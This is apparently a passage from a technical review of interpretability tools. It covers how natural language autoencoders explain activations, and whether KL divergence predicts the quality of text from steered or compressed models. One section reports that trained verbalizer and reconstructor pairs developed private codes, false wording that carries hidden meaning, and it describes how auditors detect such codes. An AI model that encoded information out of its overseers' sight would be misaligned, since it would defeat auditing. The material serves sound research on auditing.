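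Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. Before reinforcement learning, when the verbalizer and reconstructor had only learned from summaries written by another Claude model, the NLAs typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. By the end of training they explained 60 to 80 per cent. Even when an NLA explains 80 per cent of the variance, the rebuilt vector is typically 45 per cent as far from the original as the original is from the mean activation. When it explains 60 per cent, the rebuilt vector is typically 63 per cent as far.

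The descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around facts they could expect an activation to encode, and scores rose during training for all three models. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 per cent correct on one classification test. The NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two throughout, as measured by variance explained, but scored best on four of the five tests. The models also differ in what they know and represent, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction quality.

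The descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about the input's broad theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The descriptions also became less well written during training.

Bazzani and Mossing found that some useful information disappears again if training continues. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with four different recipes and three random seeds per recipe, and tracked a set of evaluations over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning. Every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that they diverged:

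| Evaluation | What the description has to reveal | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A plausible method behind an answer given without written working | Fell |
| Historical period | The era in which someone wrote a prose passage | Fell |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| Blog author's age | The age group of the writer | Flat |
| Secret word | A word that the model has learned to conceal | Rose for most of training |
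| Injected concept | A direction that the experimenter has added | Rose for most of training |

Two of the scores fell even as variance explained kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description has limited room, and that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information that helps more with reconstructing the vector. They suggest that the flat scores may instead reflect activations that hold little of the information to begin with, in which case better reconstruction could not help.

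Scoring a description by the variance it explains can give little incentive to state a detail. Suppose the topic of a text accounts for 70 per cent of the variance of the activations and a person's name for 1 per cent. A description with the correct topic and name explains 71 per cent, and one that omits the name explains 70 per cent. One with a wrong name explains about 69 per cent, because substituting one independent value for another produces an error of twice the name's variance. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the topic, but if the text is about to repeat the name, a wrong name could change the prediction completely.

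### Which words the reconstruction depends on

Dingeto tested how much the reconstructions of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B depend on individual claims in its descriptions. The reconstruction score was a cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs of activations and reconstructions and 1 is a perfect match. The descriptions scored 0.84. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, rebuilt the vector and measured the drop in the score. Of the 1,517 claims tested, only 2.1 per cent caused a drop of more than 0.05 when replaced, and 4.2 per cent caused a drop of more than 0.02.

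These percentages are lower bounds. In a control, the activation was known to encode a particular topic, and a similar procedure detected that topic only 28 per cent of the time. The overall pattern is still clear from two further checks, in which the score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. The reconstructor evidently relies on the general subject of a description and very little on its details.

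A false statement can also help reconstruction. In the template-based setting, where Dingeto could check every claim, the NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. The verbalizer used wording that was false of the story, and the reconstructor learned what that wording stood for. To detect this, Dingeto passed the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not been trained with that verbalizer. The share of coded claims that the rebuilt vector depended on fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

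Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs. Shuffling the points of a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French caused only small drops in variance explained. These results rule out codes based on word order or exact phrasing. They might not reveal the kind of code Dingeto describes, because a false claim keeps its false content when translated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so a claim's effect on the reconstruction is a poor test of whether it is true.

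Rewarding true statements directly seems to work better than relying on reconstruction to produce them. After the main training, Bazzani and Mossing trained for 50 more iterations with an added reward for claims that another language model could verify and a penalty for claims it could refute. Accuracy rose substantially, and among the other evaluations only the detection of injected concepts got worse. When they used the same reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague claims are hard to refute.

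### Testing the rebuilt vector

These evaluations of the text don't measure how the rebuilt vector affects the model. An auditor who only wants leads may not need that information, because a description can point to the right training data or the right part of a transcript even if it doesn't support a good reconstruction. The vector's effect matters for claims that a description captures what the model uses, and for experiments that edit the description to change the model's behaviour. In the rhyming experiment, a vector rebuilt from the edited description changed the ending in Haiku 3.5 but had no effect in Opus 4.6 when it fully replaced the activation. The NLA for Haiku worked at the layer where earlier research had found that the model plans the rhyme, so the choice of layer may explain the difference better than the accuracy of the reconstruction.

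A direct test would rescale the rebuilt vector to the original activation's length, substitute it for that activation, and measure task accuracy and KL under teacher forcing. To make the result interpretable, the test would also substitute the mean activation and, separately, a vector rebuilt from the description of a different text on the same topic. If the matched description preserves the prediction no better than the description of the other text, then it conveys only the topic, however much variance the NLA explains.

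The same set-up can test single claims. An auditor can change "Mary" to "John" in a description, then substitute the two rebuilt vectors in turn to see whether the name affects the model's next word. Dingeto's test would miss such an effect if the two vectors were almost equal in cosine similarity but differed along a direction to which the prediction is very sensitive. If changing a claim affects neither the rebuilt vector nor the prediction, the reconstruction doesn't support that claim, and the auditor has to check it against other evidence.

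## Judging the generated text, and whether KL predicts its quality

Papers usually report KL per token, but users read whole answers. An average KL of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over a 200-token answer, which makes a typical answer from the original model about 55 times less probable under the perturbed model. The perturbed model will therefore tend to write different answers, and someone has to read them to find out whether they are worse or just as good.

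### From single tokens to whole answers

The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log ratio between two models' probabilities for a text is the sum of the log ratios at each token. Averaging this sum over texts that the original model writes gives the chain rule for KL:

KL(whole text) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here y₁…yₜ₋₁ are the tokens before position t, the dot stands for every possible next token, and E is an average over prefixes that the original model generated.

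The source of these beginnings can change the result. Suppose a model starts its answers with "Yes" and "No" equally often, and a perturbation changes only the prediction after "No", where the KL is 0.4 nats. The KL for the whole answer is then 0.2 nats. Teacher forcing on a corpus where every answer starts with "Yes" would give 0. Scoring a perturbation on web pages therefore measures how much the predictions change there, not how much the text generated by the perturbed model differs from the original model's.

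To estimate the KL between whole answers, a researcher samples answers from the original model and runs both models over them under teacher forcing. The researcher then sums the KLs at all positions of each answer, including the token that ends it, and averages these sums across answers. The sampling temperature has to match the one used in the KL calculation. Estimating KL(Q‖P) requires answers from the perturbed model instead. This direction is worth computing for steering because a steered model can reach a state, such as a loop of repeated words, that never occurs in the original model's answers.

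At a KL of 4 nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the total variation, so someone who knew both models' probabilities might almost always be able to tell which one wrote an answer. Two good human writers with different habits could be just as easy to tell apart.

Small changes also build up under greedy decoding. If each token choice independently had a 1 per cent chance of changing, as in the earlier pruning example, 13 per cent of 200-token answers would stay identical. Real changes are likely to cluster in answers where the top two tokens often have similar probabilities. If half the answers had no chance of changing and the rest had a 2 per cent chance per token, the average would still be 1 per cent, but 51 per cent of answers would stay identical. The per-token rate alone doesn't determine this share, so the researcher has to generate the answers and count the identical ones.

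### Automatic measures of the text

Perplexity, a common automatic measure of fluency, is the exponential of a separate language model's average loss per token on the generated text. A high value suggests odd or broken text, but a very low value can be just as bad a sign, because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a steered model writes ten tokens with an average loss of 4 nats, then repeats them nine times, with a loss of only 0.1 nats on each repeated token. The average over all 100 tokens is 0.49 nats, a perplexity of 1.6. Ordinary prose with an average loss of 3 nats has a perplexity of 20 and would score much worse.

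A better reference is the perplexity of the original model's answers to the same prompts, and a large shift in either direction is a warning. The evaluating model should also be given the prompt, since fluent text on the wrong subject can have low perplexity when scored without it. The perturbed model is a poor evaluator of its own text because it tends to assign high probability to whatever it generates.

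Repetition rates detect loops, which get good perplexity scores. One such rate is the number of distinct word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs. One word written 50 times has one distinct pair among 49, so it scores 0.02. The score falls as texts get longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur, so the two models' texts should have similar lengths. A low score doesn't always indicate bad text, since songs, tables and program code repeat themselves for good reasons, and nonsense that never repeats gets a high score.

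A steered model can also write fluent answers that are nearly all the same. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, describe higher perplexity and lower diversity as drawbacks of steering diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel over many steps. Measuring diversity requires several samples per prompt.

Measures of overlap with the original output, such as the share of words in common, count every difference as a loss. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) give an example in *Superposition Without Interference?* where this would mislead. A model solved a word problem about someone called Mike who writes letters. When they replaced the SAE feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and reworded several sentences, but still reached the same correct answer, 624.

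Both solutions also call 6 pages the weekly total before doubling it. That mistake would lower the quality ratings of both runs, although the intervention didn't cause it. Miller and colleagues had fine-tuned the model with the SAE as a permanent part, so their result doesn't show what happens when an SAE is added to an unmodified model. But they scored whether the reasoning was correct separately from whether the new name appeared, which is a good design for any steering experiment.

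Overlap can also be too lenient. "The dose is 10 mg" and "The dose is 100 mg" share four of their five words. If the model samples at random, two unperturbed runs will overlap only partly, and that overlap is the baseline for the perturbed run's overlap.

Under greedy decoding, the position of the first differing token is precise and takes little compute to find. It shows how long the two runs had the same input, but not whether the difference mattered. In the carrot couplet, the two example completions first differed where one had "starving" and the other had "ferocious", which is harmless in itself. Some answers never differ, so a report should give the share of identical answers along with the median position. The report should also include a repeat run without the perturbation, because rounding alone can change a greedy choice.

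### Ratings by people and models

Only a reader can judge whether a text makes sense as a whole. A rubric works best if it has separate scores for grammar, consistency, relevance to the prompt and correctness. A single "quality" score could obscure cases where the grammar stayed perfect but the answers became wrong.

Raters shouldn't know which run produced a text. Mixing in answers from the unperturbed model shows how often they find fault with its output, and adding deliberately damaged answers shows whether they notice faults at all. If raters compare two answers side by side, each pair should appear in both orders.

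Language models can judge generated text cheaply, but their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they agree with people. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate sentences for a dataset about images that contradict common sense. The two models gave the same grammar rating to 95 per cent of text-only items. Two human raters checked 20 items, and the models' grammar ratings matched the humans' rounded average on 60 per cent of them. Ratings of how well a sentence reflected common knowledge, on a scale of 1 to 5, matched exactly on 35 per cent and within one point on 85 per cent.

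With 20 items, the true agreement on grammar could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The sentences also came from a dataset rather than a perturbed model, whose output might be easier or harder to rate.

Nearly all the grammar ratings were at the top of the scale, which makes agreement easy. If two judges independently give the top mark to 95 per cent of texts and the next mark to the rest, they agree on 90.5 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

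kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 95 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.47. A more even mix of good and bad texts would test the judges better.

Replacing the judge can change the scores. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) re-ran an older steering method in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* and got different results from the published ones. They attribute the difference to the judges, because the original work used models based on GPT-3, which OpenAI no longer offered. Researchers who save the generated texts can score them again with a newer judge.

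Detecting rare failures requires large samples. To find a rise in incoherent answers from 2 to 5 per cent with 80 per cent power, a researcher needs about 590 answers from each model. If 20 answers all look fine, the failure rate could still be well above 10 per cent.

### Change and damage

KL measures how much the distribution of texts has changed, and successful steering has to change it. Suppose 1 per cent of the original model's couplets end in "mouse" or "house", and steering raises this to 50 per cent. Grouping all texts into those with and without the new ending can't increase the KL, so the KL between whole texts must be at least

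0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.64 nats

In the other direction, KL(Q‖P) must be at least 1.61 nats. A steered model reaches these minimums only if it changes the proportions of each kind of couplet but writes each kind exactly as the original model would. Any KL above the minimum comes from other changes. The total KL includes the minimum that successful steering requires, so judging a method by the total alone would penalize it for succeeding.

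Even KL above the minimum can be harmless. Suppose a model chooses between "big" and "large" with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a perturbation swaps them. The KL at that position is 0.34 nats. If this happens at one position in ten and nothing else changes, the mean KL is 0.034 nats per token, and no reader would notice a loss of quality.

By contrast, moving 1 per cent of the probability at every position onto nonsense tokens gives a mean KL(P‖Q) of only 0.010 nats per token, as in the earlier example, but 87 per cent of 200-token samples would contain at least one nonsense token. Ranking perturbations by KL(P‖Q) would therefore favour this one, even though it spoils most of the texts.

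These are constructed cases. In practice, larger perturbations of the same kind may both change the output more and damage the text more, and KL would then be a usable warning sign. Evidence from steering partly supports this.

### Steering strength and the quality of the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of about half for the couplet experiment, but in their appendix they report that fewer than 80 per cent of completions end in "mouse" or "house" because some partially degenerate. The figures may differ because the strengths were different or because the success rate uses a stricter definition of success. One completion ended with "(Slightly humorous context intended)", which reads like a comment on the poem.

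The clean completions also had a fault. "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" is fluent but no longer rhymes with "grab it". A general coherence rating might miss this, and only a rater who checked the rhyme would notice that the model had stopped following the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the model's plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. In any of these cases, the steered vector could suppress "rabbit" without supplying a complete alternative. Steering more strongly would not necessarily help, because the vector lacks part of the plan.

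A strength that is safe in one experiment is also a poor guide to what is safe in another. To steer evaluation awareness at every layer, the team used strengths of ±0.1, which had generally preserved coherence in an earlier audit. A strength of 1.0 meant the average activation length at the middle layer, so in a model with 50 layers, additions of 0.1 that all pointed the same way would total five times that length.

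Nguyen and colleagues report both KL and scores for the generated text. Their method, RADIANT, uses classifiers to detect activations associated with undesirable answers, then edits the outputs of attention heads in one layer. The setting Γ controls how large the edit is. They tested Llama-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had two fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative.

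| Γ | KL | Rise in loss | True answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 22.2% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 28.4% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 36.1% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 44.5% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 43.5% | 84.2% |

Up to Γ = 15, the share of true answers doubled and informativeness fell by about 5 points. At Γ = 20, KL more than doubled, informativeness fell by another 6.5 points, and truthfulness stopped improving. Informativeness fell as KL rose, but the same would be true of any quantity that rises with Γ, including Γ itself. To be a useful predictor, KL has to predict quality across methods or models, where strengths aren't directly comparable.

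KL poorly predicted both how truthful and how informative the answers were. Nguyen and colleagues list four ways of editing Llama-7B's activations that all have a KL of 0.07, but the share of true answers ranges from 28 to 44 per cent. The share of informative answers ranges from 76 to 95 per cent, calculated by dividing their reported product of the two shares by the share of true answers.

KL predicts quality no better across models. In Llama-7B, a KL of 0.18 went with an 11-point fall in informativeness. In Llama2-chat-13B, RADIANT had the same KL, but informativeness fell by only about 1 point. In Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, KL was higher, at 0.27, but informativeness fell by about 3 points, less than in Llama-7B.

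Informativeness is an imperfect proxy for coherence, since an evasive answer can be fluent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the fall in informativeness at Γ = 20 to unnatural sentences, but they attribute another fall, after they made the classifiers more sensitive, to the model becoming more cautious. Both explanations are plausible, and the score can't distinguish them. Nguyen and colleagues also interpret a low KL as a sign of natural output, but these numbers support that only for increasing strengths of one method in one model.

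Ortu and colleagues tested much stronger interventions on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that writes text about images. They selected 20 attention heads that favoured what the image showed and 20 that favoured common knowledge. For a strength λ, they multiplied the first group's attention to the image by 1 − λ and the second group's attention to the text by 1 + λ. At λ = 3, the factors are −2 and 4. Attention weights are never negative in normal use, so the factor of −2 puts the model in a state that did not occur in training.

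The captions stayed readable up to λ = 3. One changed from a description of a girl holding a flag in the colours of France to a similar sentence about a "small, tattered flag". At λ = 10, a caption began "The image shows a Telephone" and then repeated the letter p. KL rose steeply up to a strength of about 3 and then more slowly, levelling off at about 12 for strongly negative λ and 18 for strongly positive λ. The captions deteriorated mostly where KL had begun to flatten, so equal increases in KL did not mean equal losses of quality.

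The team's main score also missed some of the change. They counted how often the common-knowledge word had a higher logit than the word that fitted the image, and the intervention raised this from 27 to 74 per cent. But from λ = 0 to λ = 3, the common-knowledge word's average rank among all tokens worsened from 3 to 31, so it became less likely to appear in the text. A few very low ranks could account for much of that average, so a median would have been useful.

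Zhou and colleagues studied when to steer diffusion language models, which repeat the same refinement step many times. The chain rule for KL applies to these steps as it does to tokens. In an idealized analysis, steering with strength αₜ at step t adds sₜαₜ to the intended effect and ½cₜαₜ² to the KL, where sₜ and cₜ depend on the step. For a fixed total KL, the best αₜ is proportional to sₜ/cₜ.

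Suppose that steering at a given strength adds the same KL in each of two steps, but is three times as effective in the first. Using strengths in a ratio of 3 to 1 then gives 12 per cent more of the intended effect than using equal strengths, for the same total KL. If steering works only in the first step, putting all the strength there gives 41 per cent more.

The true values of sₜ and cₜ can't be observed directly, so Zhou and colleagues estimated the timing from the growth of SAE features. In one small model, topic features reached half their final growth after 2 per cent of the steps, and sentiment features after 23 per cent. Across seven tasks and four models, concentrating the steering in the periods of growth gave a better balance of control and text quality than constant steering. Their theory uses KL as the cost, but they still had to measure the text to confirm the practical benefit.

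### Compressed models

Compression is a useful comparison because it aims to leave the output unchanged, so nearly all of the KL is unwanted. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that average KL correlated well with the share of flipped answers, and that compressed models with many flips did worse than the originals on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with a language model as the judge.

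KL and text quality are linked mostly because both depend on how severely the model is compressed. Storing weights in fewer bits adds error throughout a model, which raises KL, changes more of the model's choices between nearly tied options and eventually makes the writing worse. KL may not correctly rank the quality of two compressed models when one has small errors everywhere and the other has large errors on a few topics.

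KL also increases whether an answer flips from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the original model is usually right, compressing it should correct fewer answers than it makes wrong. On hard questions, which the original often gets wrong, the two kinds of flip can nearly balance, and KL is then a weak predictor of accuracy.

Short outputs can also make two versions look more alike than they are. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changing the number format never changed the first token in 100 prompts, but the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If later tokens changed independently at that rate, only 0.2 per cent of 200-token answers would be identical. Later tokens may also be more or less likely to change than the first, so the test has to cover answers as long as the ones people will read.

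### A few decisive tokens

A mean KL of 0.02 nats could come from the same KL at every position, or from a KL of 0.5 nats at 4 per cent of positions and zero elsewhere. In a 200-token answer, the second case changes the predictions at eight positions. If those positions determine the approach to a problem, the changes could affect whether the answer is right.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tested this idea on models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so it compares two sets of weights rather than perturbing activations. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the two fine-tuned versions, SimpleRL and DAPO, are named after their training methods. The team used a fine-tuned model to generate solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between its output distribution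 and the base model's at every position.

JSD was close to zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. Yet SimpleRL solved 25.5 per cent of the 2024 problems and DAPO solved 44.8 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for the base model.

To test whether the few divergent positions caused the difference, the team let one model write and switched to the other for a single token wherever JSD exceeded a threshold. The first model then continued from the altered text. The table counts only switches that changed the token.

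| Main writer | Source of the swapped tokens | Swapped tokens per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, swapping 13 tokens from SimpleRL into each of the base model's answers, about 1.5 per cent of the text, raised accuracy from 5.3 to over 14 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for SimpleRL itself. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the effect did not depend on one critical word.

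The base model's accuracy rose when some of its tokens were replaced with SimpleRL's, and SimpleRL's accuracy fell when the swap was reversed. Disruption from switching between models could explain the fall but not the rise. These results also show a limit of divergence as a measure of quality. JSD is symmetric, so at a given position it is the same whichever model is writing, and it doesn't indicate whether a swap will raise or lower accuracy.

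Coherence ratings might also have missed the damage. The base model's tokens were mostly plausible in context, and some were interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. The solutions went wrong later, after the altered text had led the model to continue differently. Tasks with a correct answer therefore need a separate accuracy score.

These results show that a small average divergence can accompany a large change in performance, but not that this is common when an activation is perturbed. Reinforcement learning optimized the models' answers to problems of this kind, which favors changes at decisive tokens. An SAE's error isn't optimized to change the answers and may be spread more evenly. The pattern varied even among fine-tuned models, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

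The same experiment would work for perturbations. The original model generates an answer, and at positions with a high KL the researcher inserts the token that the perturbed model would have chosen. If a few insertions reproduce the loss of accuracy, those positions are decisive. As a control, the researcher would make the same number of insertions at other positions where the two models choose different tokens. Without that control, a high KL might seem important only because the two models rarely choose different tokens where KL is low.

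Checking a high percentile of KL takes less work than judging the generated text, and it would reveal the uneven case with eight altered predictions. It can't identify which of those predictions matter, because a change from "big" to "large" can have the same KL as a change from adding to multiplying.

### Thresholds and how far authors have checked them

Researchers have used limits on KL or related measures for several purposes, and the checks behind them differ just as much.

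| Source | Limit | Purpose | Check against output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortu and colleagues | KL below 10 | Choosing a range of steering strengths | They read captions at several strengths |
| *Sparse but Critical* | JSD above 0.1 | Labelling positions as strongly changed | Token swaps at divergent positions changed accuracy |
| *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* | Mean KL at most 1% above that of a paired SAE | Accepting a new training method | The SAEs passed but did worse at choosing names |
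| Nguyen and colleagues | None; they report KL after choosing the strength | Showing that the edit changes little | Truth and informativeness scores from judge models |

Ortu and colleagues' KL limit of 10 is far above the values of 0.01 to 0.27 that Nguyen and colleagues report. If the limit is an average per token, it would normally mean that the original model's likely tokens had become almost impossible. But they compared captions that the model had generated separately. The model's predictions at the same position can differ greatly between two good captions with different wording, which raises the KL without any loss of quality. If the limit is instead a sum over a caption of 50 tokens, it amounts to 0.2 nats per token. Either way, it is specific to their procedure and can't serve as a general standard for readable text.

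Their check was also informal. They read the captions themselves, knowing the strength of each intervention, and then set the KL limit at about the strength where they had seen the quality change. This is a sensible way to choose a working range, but it doesn't test whether the limit would separate good captions from bad ones in another model or for another kind of intervention.

Testing a KL limit properly requires texts from many perturbations, weak and strong, rated by people who don't know the KL values. The researcher sets the limit on one part of the data and applies it to the rest. The most useful result is the share of perturbations below the limit whose texts the raters still found worse than the original model's. The test data should include kinds of perturbation not used to set the limit, because a limit that works for random noise may fail for steering.

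The analysis should also compare KL with simpler predictors, such as the strength of the perturbation. If strength alone predicts the ratings as well as KL does within each method, KL is useful only for comparisons between methods, and the researcher should report its accuracy on those comparisons separately.
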